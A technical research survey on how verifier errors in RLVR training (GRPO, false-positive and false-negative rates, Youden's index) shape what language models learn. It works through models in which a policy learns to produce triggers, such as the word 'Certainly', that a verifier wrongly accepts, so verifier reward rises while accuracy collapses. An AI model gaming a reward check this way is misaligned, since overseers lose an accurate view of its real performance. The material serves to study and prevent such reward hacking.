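# Systematic and random verifier error in reinforcement learning, and which false positives a policy learns to exploit

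## How verifiers reward a policy and how they err

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model, or policy, writes several answers to a problem. The program, or verifier, marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the answers marked right more probable. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name. It kept the objective of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, but replaced the learned model of human preferences with a checking function.

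Two verifiers with similar error rates can have very different effects on a model trained against them. Suppose one verifier grades arithmetic correctly and then flips 5% of its verdicts at random. Another also grades correctly, except that it accepts any answer containing the word "Certainly", which appears in 5% of the policy's wrong answers at the start of training. At that point the second verifier is slightly more accurate, since it never rejects a right answer. But the policy can learn to write "Certainly", whereas it can't learn to exploit the random flips, because they don't depend on what the answer says. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models against verifiers of the second kind, using "Certainly" as the accepted word in one experiment and "python" in another.

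### From a verdict to an update

How a verifier checks an answer depends on the task. Usually it compares a mathematical answer with an answer key, or runs unit tests that submitted code must pass. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also includes simple format checks. Where no clean test exists, a second language model often acts as judge. Each kind of verifier makes different errors. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), mentions string matchers that may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", unit tests that pass incorrect programs, and judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon.

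*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of training in four steps, which are the same for any verifier. First, the policy samples a group of responses, or rollouts, to the same prompt. The verifier then gives each rollout a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it. Next, the algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group to compute each rollout's advantage. Finally, it adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

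The comparison within a group is the distinctive part of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The standard algorithm before it trained a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and takes the group's own average as the yardstick. For rollout i in a group of G,

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

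where r_i is the rollout's reward and std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Some variants leave out the division. The original version also limits how far a single update can go and adds a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference distribution, usually the model's own before reinforcement learning began.

In this scheme every token of a response receives the same advantage. A verdict on the final number therefore strengthens or weakens the whole response, including its opening word and layout, so a word can be reinforced even if it has no bearing on the arithmetic.

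Mroueh shows that when rewards are only 0 or 1 and the verifier accepts a share p of the group, each accepted rollout gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each rejected one gets −√(p/(1−p)). The fewer rollouts the verifier accepts, the larger the advantage each accepted one gets. If it accepts all or none of them, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the verdicts.

### A group of eight

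If two of eight rollouts are correct and the verifier makes no mistakes, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout then gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. A single wrong verdict changes the mean and standard deviation, which changes the normalized reward of all eight rollouts.

| Verdicts | Accepted | Advantage of accepted rollouts | Advantage of rejected rollouts |
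|---|---|---|---|
| No mistake | 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| One wrong response accepted | 3 of 8 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One correct response rejected | 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

Accepting a wrong response raises its advantage from −0.58 to +1.29, equal to that of the two correct ones, whose advantage falls by about a quarter. The five remaining wrong responses get pushed down harder than before. So the policy learns to repeat the accepted mistake as strongly as it learns to repeat the right answer. Nothing in the rewards distinguishes the wrong response from the correct ones, since all three have a reward of 1 and the same advantage. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a trainer can observe during RLVR is not, in general, enough to detect or identify accepted errors.

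When the verifier rejects one of two correct responses, the accepted one gets +2.65, more than it would have had from a perfect verifier, while the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones. If the two correct responses used the same method and differed only in notation, their effects on the method partly cancel, leaving a net push toward it. The policy also learns to write the answer in the form that the verifier accepts.

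The wrong rejection reduces the summed advantage of the two correct responses slightly more than the wrong acceptance does. The sum is 3.46 with no mistake, 2.58 after the wrong acceptance and 2.27 after the wrong rejection. But only the wrong acceptance gives an incorrect response a positive advantage, which this sum leaves out. Whether this matters in the long run depends on whether the verifier again rewards the mistake in that response, or a similar one.

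The imbalance is greatest on a prompt the policy cannot yet solve. With a perfect verifier, eight wrong responses all get an advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing from them. If the verifier accepts one of them, that response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, so the only response reinforced is a wrong one.

### Rates and symbols

A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses accepted; the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses rejected. Youden's index combines them:

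J = 1 − FPR − FNR

J is the rate at which the verifier accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information about correctness, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones. The coin-flipping checker from the opening has an FPR and an FNR of 5% each, so its J is 0.90. The word checker starts with an FPR of 5% and an FNR of zero, so its J is 0.95. If the policy came to open every response with "Certainly", the word checker's FPR would rise to 100% and its J would fall to zero, even though its code had not changed.

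The FPR is easy to confuse with the share of accepted responses that are wrong. In the group of eight with one false positive, the verifier accepted one of the six wrong responses, so the FPR was about 17%. But one of the three responses it accepted was wrong, or about 33%. Studies of training often report the second figure because it describes the responses that were rewarded. It rises when correct answers are scarce, even if the verifier is no worse.

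The notation is easy to confuse because it varies between papers. Rad and colleagues write δ_FP and δ_FN for the FPR and FNR, while Gupta and Joshi write ρ⁺ and ρ⁻. Xin (2026) reports in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* that another group uses ρ₀ and ρ₁ for the same pair. Mroueh uses p for the probability that the verifier accepts a response, while Rad and colleagues use it for the probability that the response is bad.

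All of these quantities depend on a standard of correctness, which the designer must choose. Gupta and Joshi point out that a right answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning. Egashira and colleagues call the average reward from the training verifier the verifier reward, and the average that a correct verifier would give under the chosen standard the oracle reward. Only the verifier reward is visible in ordinary use. The two can move in opposite directions during training, and Moya and colleagues work out the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls with a fixed verifier.

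### Which errors a policy can act on

Egashira and colleagues formalize the distinction between the coin-flipper and the word checker. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, so the verifier's FPR and FNR stay constant throughout training. An error is systematic if it also depends on the prompt and the response, for instance on a keyword or on how close a wrong number is to the true one. The rates can then drift as the policy changes what it writes.

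This definition leaves out whether the verifier would make the same mistake again if it saw the same response. That matters in practice, so we distinguish three cases.

In the simplest case, the verifier errs at random, independently each time it grades a response. If it flips 5% of verdicts, about a third of groups of eight responses contain at least one wrong verdict. But a wrong response that is accepted once is no more likely than any other wrong response to be accepted the next time. On average, a wrong response earns a reward equal to the FPR, and a correct one earns J more. Subtracting the group mean removes the part common to both and leaves a weaker version of the true signal.

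Redrawn errors can affect a whole group of rollouts at once. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also flipped the verdicts of whole groups, which reverses the sign of every advantage. In the group of eight, the correct responses would get −1.73 and the wrong ones +0.58. If this happens to one group in ten, the average advantage over many encounters is still 80% of the clean one and has the same sign. Correctness is still the only feature of a response that affects its average advantage.

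A checker could compute a hash of the exact text of the prompt and response, and err whenever the hash falls in the lowest 5% of its range. This error is systematic by definition because it is a function of the text, and the same response to the same prompt always gets the same wrong verdict. Yet the misjudged responses have nothing in common that a policy could learn from some prompts and apply to others. According to Gupta and Joshi, training can teach a policy to provoke or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones. That is true of this error only in the narrow sense that the policy can memorize individual cases if it meets them again.

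This is why repeated prompts matter. If each prompt appears once, a persistent error without a pattern is practically the same as a redrawn one, apart from duplicates within a single group. If prompts repeat many times, a wrong response that the verifier always accepts is reinforced every time the policy samples it, and the effect accumulates, whereas redrawn errors would average out. Mroueh's analysis suggests a limit to this. In his idealized version of GRPO, with a KL penalty and a policy free to take any distribution on each prompt, training multiplies the probability of all accepted responses to a prompt by the same factor. The accepted mistake becomes more likely relative to the rejected responses, but its odds against the accepted correct answers stay the same as in the reference model. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so this result is only a guide to how training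 would affect each prompt in isolation.

Persistent errors usually come from weak unit tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, describes such an error as "a standing reward for a specific wrong program on a specific task". His experiment ran for 400 steps on only 250 programming tasks, so the policy must have seen some tasks more than once. Plesner and colleagues also trained on a small set, 374 problems, but redrew the errors each time a problem came up, and they state that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots. Egashira and colleagues trained on about 32,000 arithmetic problems without repeating any. Their models could not have benefited from memorizing an answer that happened to be rewarded on a particular problem, so anything they learned from a faulty verifier had to carry over to other problems.

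Errors that follow a feature carry over from one prompt to another. The feature that sets off the error is its trigger. A policy that has earned reward for writing "Certainly" on one sum can write it on every other sum, so the trigger can recur even if no prompt does. But a policy gets no reward from a trigger it never produces. Gupta and Joshi therefore call a systematic false positive exploitable only if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitability depends on both the policy and the verifier, so the same false positive may be exploitable for one model but not for another.

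These cases have led to three views of how verifier error affects training. Rad and colleagues hold that the net error rate determines the outcome, and that as long as J is positive, errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. Egashira and colleagues hold that the pattern of the errors determines the outcome, and that false positives tied to a feature the policy can learn to produce may be amplified until training stalls below its usual level or collapses. Zhang found, using small models and short runs, that the weak tests in a suite in actual use mostly reward mistakes the model was already making, and that this inflates the training reward with little measurable harm to performance on held-out tasks.

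## The view that only the net error rate matters

Rad and colleagues argue that as long as J is positive, errors slow learning but don't change its outcome, a view they sum up as "rate, not fate". Their argument starts from a model of what GRPO does to the responses to a single prompt, and it relies on little more than the two error rates and the formula for the advantage.

### From error rates to a law of motion

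A language model can give an enormous number of different responses to a prompt, but most are variations on a few approaches. Rad and colleagues therefore sort responses into reasoning modes, such as a standard method or a recurring mistake. They treat each prompt as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines and learns from the payouts. Each mode is one machine, and it is good if it ends in a correct answer and bad otherwise. They track p, the probability that the policy picks any bad mode, so the policy's accuracy on the prompt is 1 − p.

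The verifier accepts a good response with probability 1 − FNR and a bad one with probability FPR. The average reward q is therefore

q(p) = (1 − p)(1 − FNR) + p · FPR = (1 − FNR) − J·p

Every reward is either 0 or 1, so the standard deviation follows from the average: σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)).

The expected advantages follow from GRPO's formula. A good response earns 1 − FNR on average, which exceeds q by J·p, so its expected advantage is J·p/σ(p). A bad response earns FPR on average, which falls short of q by J(1 − p), so its expected advantage is −J(1 − p)/σ(p). The gap between the two is

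J/σ(p)

The earlier group of eight had two correct responses and a p of 0.75. A perfect verifier gave advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, a gap of 2.31. The coin-flipping checker, with a J of 0.90, has an average gap of about 2.02 at the same p.

The last step is to turn this gap into a change in p. Suppose a single number z, the logit, controls the policy's choice between good and bad, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Averaged over the responses the policy might sample, one update with learning rate η changes z by −η·p(1 − p)·J/σ(p). A change in z in turn moves p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two gives the law of motion:

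dp/dt = −η · (J/σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

Here t is the number of training steps. When p is strictly between 0 and 1, every factor on the right other than J and the leading minus sign is positive, so the sign of J alone determines the direction of change.

With several good and several bad modes, the equation gains a factor that depends on how concentrated the policy is within each kind. This factor is always positive, so it can change the speed but not the direction. GRPO's limit on update size has no effect when steps are small. Sampling finite groups adds random fluctuations around the path, which shrink with the square root of the group size. A KL penalty, however, changes the end point because it holds p at a level between 0 and 1.

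The law has three regimes:

- If J > 0, p falls toward zero and accuracy rises toward 100%.
- If J = 0, p has no tendency to move either way.
- If J < 0, p rises toward 1, and the policy unlearns whatever it could do at the start.

The boundary is at FPR + FNR = 1. If a verifier wrongly accepts 40% of bad responses and wrongly rejects 40% of good ones, the sum is 0.8, which is below the boundary, so training in this model eventually produces a perfect policy. The exception is a policy that starts at p = 1, because it never generates a correct response to reinforce.

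### How much slower

The cost of the errors comes from comparing the law with and without them at the same p. A perfect verifier has J = 1 and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the speed with errors by the speed without them leaves

J · √(p(1 − p)) / σ(p)

If half the responses are wrong and the two error rates are equal, both standard deviations are ½ and the ratio is exactly J. A verifier with J = 0.5 then halves the speed, so the policy needs about twice as many steps. The paper's formula for this ratio has 1/J, which is the ratio of training times, instead of J. This looks like a misprint, because it would mean that worse verifiers speed up learning. The paper goes on to give twice the steps for J = 0.5, and the project page by Rad and colleagues has a simplified law in which speed is proportional to J.

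Needing twice as many steps is also the best case when the two error rates are equal. With an FPR and an FNR of 25% each, the speed ratio is 0.5 when half the responses are wrong, but 0.33 when one in ten is wrong and 0.11 when one in a hundred is. Solving the equation for this verifier shows that the policy needs about 2.4 times as many steps as with a perfect one to get from 10% to 90% accuracy, and about five times as many to get from 50% to 99%.

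The drag near the end comes from false negatives. If the verifier sometimes rejects correct responses, it keeps doing so even when almost every response is correct, and σ(p) settles at a constant σ₀ = √(FNR(1 − FNR)). For small p the law then reduces to dp/dt ≈ −(ηJ/σ₀)p², whose solution shrinks like 1/t:

p ≈ σ₀/(ηJt)

If the FNR is zero, the verifier rejects only wrong responses. As these become rare, σ(p) shrinks to about √(Jp), and dividing by it magnifies the few rejections that remain. The error then falls like 1/t²:

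p ≈ 4/(η²Jt²)

To halve the remaining error, the total number of training steps must double when the FNR is above zero, but grow only about 1.4 times when it is zero. False negatives therefore change the shape of the learning curve as well as stretching it. In the model, the policy still reaches the same endpoint, but it can take much longer to get there.

### Coin-flip errors in code generation

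Rad and colleagues tested the law on Python programming with Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on 10,239 problems and treated the unit test results as the truth. They randomly flipped verdicts, each independently, at a fixed FPR and FNR. Training used eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty, and ran for 1,410 steps, or two passes through the data. The table gives the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs.

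| J | FPR and FNR | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% and 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% and 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% and 70%, or 70% and 0% | 16.0% or 14.6% | +3.2 or +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% and 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% and 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The change was in the predicted direction in every row. The model barely changed when J was 0, but lowering J to −0.1 left it able to solve almost nothing.

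The experiment by Rad and colleagues supports the claim that a positive J leads to improvement better than it supports the claim that all runs with a positive J reach the same end point. The gains were roughly proportional to J. A J of 0.7 brought 73% of the clean gain, and a J of 0.3 brought between 23% and 40%. After a fixed number of steps, runs could show this pattern because they were at different points along one path or because each had its own lower ceiling. Rad and colleagues take no position on where longer training would have ended.

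The run at J = −0.1 also fell further than the law would suggest. With J close to zero, p should have moved several times more slowly than at J = 0.3, yet the model lost nearly all its ability in the time the other runs took to gain two or three points. Rad and colleagues suggest that a declining policy may write longer responses that exceed the 4,000-token limit. Their training software gives truncated responses a reward of zero, which would lower the effective J further. If they are right, an experiment designed to study random errors also contained an error that depended on response length.

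### Forty percent of verdicts reversed in mathematics

An earlier result seems to support the view even more strongly. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO, GRPO's predecessor, with four rollouts per question and no KL penalty. With a set probability, they reversed the rewards of all four rollouts for a question at once.

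At a flip rate of 40%, J is only 0.2, but accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. At 50%, where J is zero, training collapsed. The smaller Qwen-2.5-3B also came close to its score without flips when 40% of questions were flipped, though under noise it converged noticeably more slowly than the 7B model.

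The 7B model learned faster than the law predicts. A J of 0.2 should make learning about five times slower, yet performance levelled off within 150 steps. At the lower flip rates, convergence was about as fast as with clean rewards. Something other than the weakened correctness signal must have been helping.

Lv and colleagues think that wrong answers often contain sound reasoning, so rewarding them still teaches the model useful habits. To test this, they stopped checking answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases such as "First I need to", with a penalty for repetition. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, then declined because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space to answer. Most of the rise in accuracy from 5% to above 70% therefore required no information about which answers were correct.

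Other work on the same model family supports this. The Interconnects newsletter post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that Qwen 2.5 Math 7B gained at least 15 points on MATH-500 even from random or broken rewards, compared with 24.6 points from correct ones. Still, Lv and colleagues' runs collapsed at 50%, which suggests that their model did depend on some remaining signal. Their result is consistent with the claim that J must be positive, but it is a poor measure of how much information a noisy verifier provides.

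Lv and colleagues also found a case that contradicts the law. When they flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 fell to 0%. J was then 0.4, so the model should have learned slowly. They attribute the failure to the model's weak reasoning, which also limited its learning with clean rewards. The equation suggests a related explanation. When nearly every response is wrong, p²(1 − p)² is close to zero, and random fluctuations may overwhelm the small average push toward correct answers. But the averaged equation does not allow accuracy to fall to zero when J is positive.

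### Whole-group flips and the form of the noise

The most careful measurements of tolerance to random error come from Plesner and colleagues, in the September 2026 revision of their paper. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three unit tests each, using 16 rollouts per prompt. The reward was the share of tests passed. With a set probability, they reversed every test result for a whole group of rollouts.

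Such a flip turns every advantage A into −A, because each reward's distance from the mean changes sign while the standard deviation stays the same. If the flip rate is f (Plesner and colleagues write p), the expected advantage is

(1 − f)·A + f·(−A) = (1 − 2f)·A

The factor 1 − 2f also equals J for this verifier. It is positive when the flip rate f is below 50%, so the average policy update is still in the right direction.

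The table shows average scores on 90 validation problems, taken over two evaluations late in training, with three to six runs at each noise level. The model scored 0.487 before training.

| Flip rate | J | Score | Difference from clean, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 | – | – |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
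| 15% | 0.7 | 0.885 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.876 | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The observed loss is at most one point at error rates up to 20% and about two points at 30%. The intervals include losses of around three points at 20% and four at 30%, and they cover only variation between training runs on the same 90 problems. Plesner and colleagues therefore decline to name a safe error rate.

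A pure slowdown would produce a flat stretch followed by a steep drop if training ran long enough for moderately slowed runs to catch up. The clean runs reached their best scores around step 209 on average, and the last evaluation in the table was at step 259. But the law doesn't translate directly into step counts here. Adam, the optimizer in these runs, rescales updates based on the recent size of the gradients, so an average gradient that is 40% weaker doesn't necessarily produce steps that are 40% smaller.

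Some of the improvement may also have come from learning to finish an answer and present it as code, rather than from writing more correct code. A response without a properly marked block of code received −0.25, and Plesner and colleagues never flipped this penalty, so the policy could learn to avoid it even at a flip rate of 50%. Runs at that rate peaked at 0.599 on average, well above the starting score, before most of the gain disappeared.

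A smaller check on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, gave peak scores of 0.600 with clean rewards, 0.604 with 5% flips and 0.603 with 30%. The untrained model scored 0.540. Each setting had one run, so the differences between the trained models mean little.

Plesner and colleagues also compared four ways of distributing errors at the same 10% rate. They flipped single test results, all results for one rollout, one test's results across a group of rollouts, or all results for the group.

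| What flips together | Qwen3 8B, final score | GLM4 9B, final score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| The whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test across the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| One rollout | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| A single test result | 0.852 | 0.864 |

All four kinds of noise have the same error rates and give any particular response the same expected reward, but the policies did better when errors affected a group together. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The result still goes against an assumption of Lv and colleagues, who flipped whole questions because they expected flips of individual responses to do little more than slow convergence.

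The derivation suggests why independent errors could be worse. Flipping a whole group's verdicts leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the average signal is only multiplied by J. Flipping verdicts independently also increases the spread within the group, σ(p). At a verifier error rate of 10%, when one response in ten is actually incorrect, whole-group flips keep 80% of the clean advantage gap, while independent flips keep about 62%. So even for random errors, J determines the direction of learning but not its speed. Plesner and colleagues caution that such algebra doesn't establish which kind of noise yields the better model, and in their results the two kinds of rollout-level noise didn't rank consistently across both models.

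### Models as judges

Experimenters chose the errors in all these runs, but Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B with other language models as verifiers. These predicted, without running the code, whether it would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's validation score peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869, close to the clean runs' final 0.884. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after only 39 steps and then fell to 0.652.

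Both judges recognized more than 90% of the passing results, but the smaller judge's approvals were less often correct. During training, the reward from the smaller judge rose while the score on executed tests fell. The law can explain this fall in accuracy only if J had become negative on the responses the policy was then writing. Alternatively, the policy may have learned to produce particular mistakes that the judge accepted. Plesner and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with such over-optimization, but they did only one training run per judge and measured the reward and the test score on different sets of problems.

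Lv and colleagues had seen a similar divide with learned reward models, which score open-ended answers instead of checking them. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B against reward models with accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65%, and had GPT-4o compare the resulting policies on 200 questions. The policy trained with the 85% model won only 4% more comparisons than it lost against the policy trained with the 75% model, but about 25% more against the one trained with the 65% model. The 65% model's scores also varied much less from answer to answer, so accuracy may not be the only cause of the larger gap.

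### The same leniency toward every mistake

The derivation used a single FPR for all wrong responses. Rad and colleagues call this assumption block symmetry, meaning that all bad modes have the same expected advantage, and so do all good ones. The error rates can drift as the policy changes, and the equation still gives the direction at each moment, using the current J. But at any given moment, the verifier has to accept all wrong responses at the same rate.

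Under that condition, no mistake has a lasting advantage over another. When J is positive, the most common mistakes lose their share of the wrong responses to rarer ones, and eventually all the mistakes disappear. Among the correct approaches, the one that was most common at the start takes over.

The experiments with artificial noise meet this condition by construction, since the decision to flip a verdict did not depend on which mistake a response contained. They test what follows from the assumption, but not whether it holds. Verifiers in actual use may not satisfy it. Zhang places weak test suites well inside the region where J is positive and reports no amplification there, but a positive J doesn't rule out amplification.

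The checker that accepts any answer containing "Certainly" shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose a quarter of the policy's responses are correct, and 5% of the wrong ones contain the word. J is then 0.95, so according to the law, the policy should learn almost as fast as with a perfect verifier. But each wrong response with "Certainly" gets an expected advantage of +1.57, the same as a correct response, while the other wrong responses get −0.64. The law uses only the average over all wrong responses, which is −0.52.

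## The view that learnable errors are amplified

As the word checker shows, an FPR averaged over all wrong responses can be low even when the verifier rewards a few of them every time. Egashira and colleagues conclude that error rates measured before training can't predict how training will end. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. A model with three kinds of response shows how a policy can come to rely on a rare error, and what conditions prevent this.

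### Splitting the wrong responses

Suppose each response to a prompt is correct, wrong in an ordinary way, or wrong and marked by a trigger. Let c, w and h be the shares of these three types in the policy's output, and let a_c, a_w and a_h be the rates at which the verifier accepts them. The model of Rad and colleagues is the special case where a_w = a_h.

The simplest rule for how the shares change is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Each type grows or shrinks in proportion to the gap between its own success and the average:

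dh/dt = h · (a_h − q), where q = c·a_c + w·a_w + h·a_h

The equations for c and w have the same form, and time is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. Rad and colleagues derive this equation from an update that penalizes the policy at each step for moving away from its current distribution. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would scale the rates of change of all three shares by the same factor, so events would still happen in the same order.

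The average q drops out when two types are compared:

d/dt ln(h/c) = a_h − a_c

If the verifier accepts triggers more often than correct answers, the ratio of triggers to correct answers grows exponentially, however small it is at the start. This growth depends only on how often the verifier accepts each of the two, so the FPR, which averages over all wrong responses, doesn't appear in the formula.

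This result is derived from a simple model, not measured. The model treats one prompt in isolation and uses exact averages, so it leaves out the chance that a rare trigger never appears among the sampled rollouts.

### A trigger in one response out of a thousand

Suppose 20% of the policy's responses are correct and 0.1% contain the trigger. The verifier always accepts the trigger, accepts correct answers 90% of the time and never accepts an ordinary mistake. The initial FPR is 0.1/80, or about 0.13%, and J is about 0.90, so the verifier is good by either measure.

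| Time | Correct | Trigger | Ordinary wrong | J | Verifier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 0.1% | 79.9% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 89.6% | 0.7% | 9.8% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 8.9 | 98.7% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 0.0% | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| 53 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | −0.10 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.0% | −0.10 | 1.00 |

Correct answers start out 200 times as common as triggers, and this ratio shrinks exponentially at a rate of 0.1, so the two are equally common after ln(200)/0.1, or about 53 time units. Before then, the policy appears to have learned the task. Its accuracy reaches 90% after about 4 units and stays above that level until about 31. Stopping training at 20 units would give a model that is right 96% of the time. Verifier reward rises throughout training, even while accuracy falls from 99% to below 1%.

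As training removes the ordinary mistakes, triggers make up a growing share of the remaining wrong responses. The FPR therefore approaches 100% while triggers are only a few percent of the output, and J settles at 1 − 1 − 0.1 = −0.1. J depends on both the verifier and the policy, so a value measured on the starting policy applies only to the start of training.

The table also shows what remains true of the J law. Accuracy peaks at exactly the moment J reaches zero, because in this model

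dc/dt = c(1 − c) · J

The current J therefore gives the direction of learning, but a positive J at the start doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since J may not stay positive.

In this model, the FPR can never exceed the verifier's acceptance rate for the kind of mistake it accepts most often. If that rate is below the acceptance rate for correct answers, J stays positive whatever the policy learns. A trainer would therefore want to know the highest acceptance rate among the kinds of mistake the policy can produce. Random sampling is a poor way to find it. In the example, one wrong response in 800 contains the trigger, so an audit of 500 randomly chosen wrong responses would miss the trigger more than half the time.

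### When the verifier accepts both equally

The trigger displaces correct answers in the example only because the verifier rejects a tenth of them. If it accepted all of them, neither would have an advantage, and the ratio of 1 trigger to 200 correct answers would never change. Training would end with 99.5% correct answers and 0.5% triggers. J would still fall to zero, because the verifier would accept every wrong response that remained. A policy can therefore be almost perfect even if J is zero at the end of training.

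Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, prove that any update that multiplies probabilities by a function of the reward preserves the odds between equally rewarded responses. Mroueh's idealized GRPO with a KL penalty is one such update. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, explains why the penalty matters. With rewards of 0 and 1, every policy that produces only accepted responses earns the maximum reward, whether those responses are all correct, all triggers or a mixture. A KL penalty breaks the tie, and as it becomes very small, the best policy approaches the starting model restricted to the responses that the verifier accepts.

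Plain gradient ascent on the logits behaves differently. Rad and colleagues' law for GRPO rests on this kind of update, in which the change to a response's logit is also proportional to how often the policy produces it. For two responses that the verifier always accepts, Li and colleagues derive

d/dt ln(h/c) = (h − c)(1 − q)

The more common response therefore becomes even more common relative to the other, until the verifier accepts nearly everything the policy produces. A trigger that appears in 0.1% of responses becomes rarer relative to the right answer on a prompt that the policy solves 20% of the time. On a prompt that the policy solves once in 10,000 attempts, the same trigger starts out ten times as common as the right answer, and that ratio grows.

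The choice of update rule matters even more when the trigger has the higher acceptance rate. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, study three options with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which could stand for the trigger, the correct answer and an ordinary mistake. They compare two starting policies. The first gives the best option a probability of 5% and the second-best 1%, and the other reverses these. The policy converges quickly on the best option from the first start, but from the other, the second-best option's logit initially grows more than four times as fast as the best option's.

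Under this rule, the option with the highest reward still becomes dominant eventually, but this can take a very long time. In the example with a trigger share of 0.1%, an approximate solution of the plain gradient equations puts the takeover at more than two million time units, compared with 53 under replicator dynamics. The policy reaches 90% accuracy in about 11 units, so no realistic run would last long enough for the trigger to become dominant. The exponential takeover therefore depends on which optimizer is assumed as well as on the verifier.

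Neither equation accounts for shared parameters or Adam's rescaling of updates. Li and colleagues note that under Adam, a false positive that starts out rarer than the correct answer can overtake it even when both earn the same reward, which is impossible under either equation.

### How shared parameters can favor an error

Moya and colleagues allow for shared parameters by working with groups of responses: correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response. For each group, let s be the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Accepted errors then gain on correct responses whenever

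(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + share · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

where "share" is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. The second term is never negative, and for given directions it grows with that share, so errors can reinforce their own growth. The first term measures a side effect. A change that favors correct responses over rejected ones may also favor accepted errors over correct responses, for instance if both depend on the same habit of writing. This term can also be negative, in which case learning the task helps to suppress the errors.

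In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, the outcome depended on what share of the accepted responses were errors at the start. At 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout. The plain gradient equation for separate responses does not account for the later decline in the 30% case, because under that equation the less common of two equally rewarded modes should become rarer.

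### Weaker triggers and harmless words

A trigger that the verifier accepts less often than correct answers can still spread early in training, when most of the policy's answers are wrong and the average reward is lower than the trigger's. Suppose the verifier accepts the trigger half the time, and the policy starts with 10% triggers and 2% correct answers. Under replicator dynamics, with correct answers again accepted 90% of the time, the trigger's share rises to about 32% at time 4.5. By then the average reward has reached 0.5, the same as the trigger's, so the trigger's share starts to fall. At time 10 it is about 8%, and accuracy is 91%. The early rise would look like the start of a takeover, even though it reverses without intervention.

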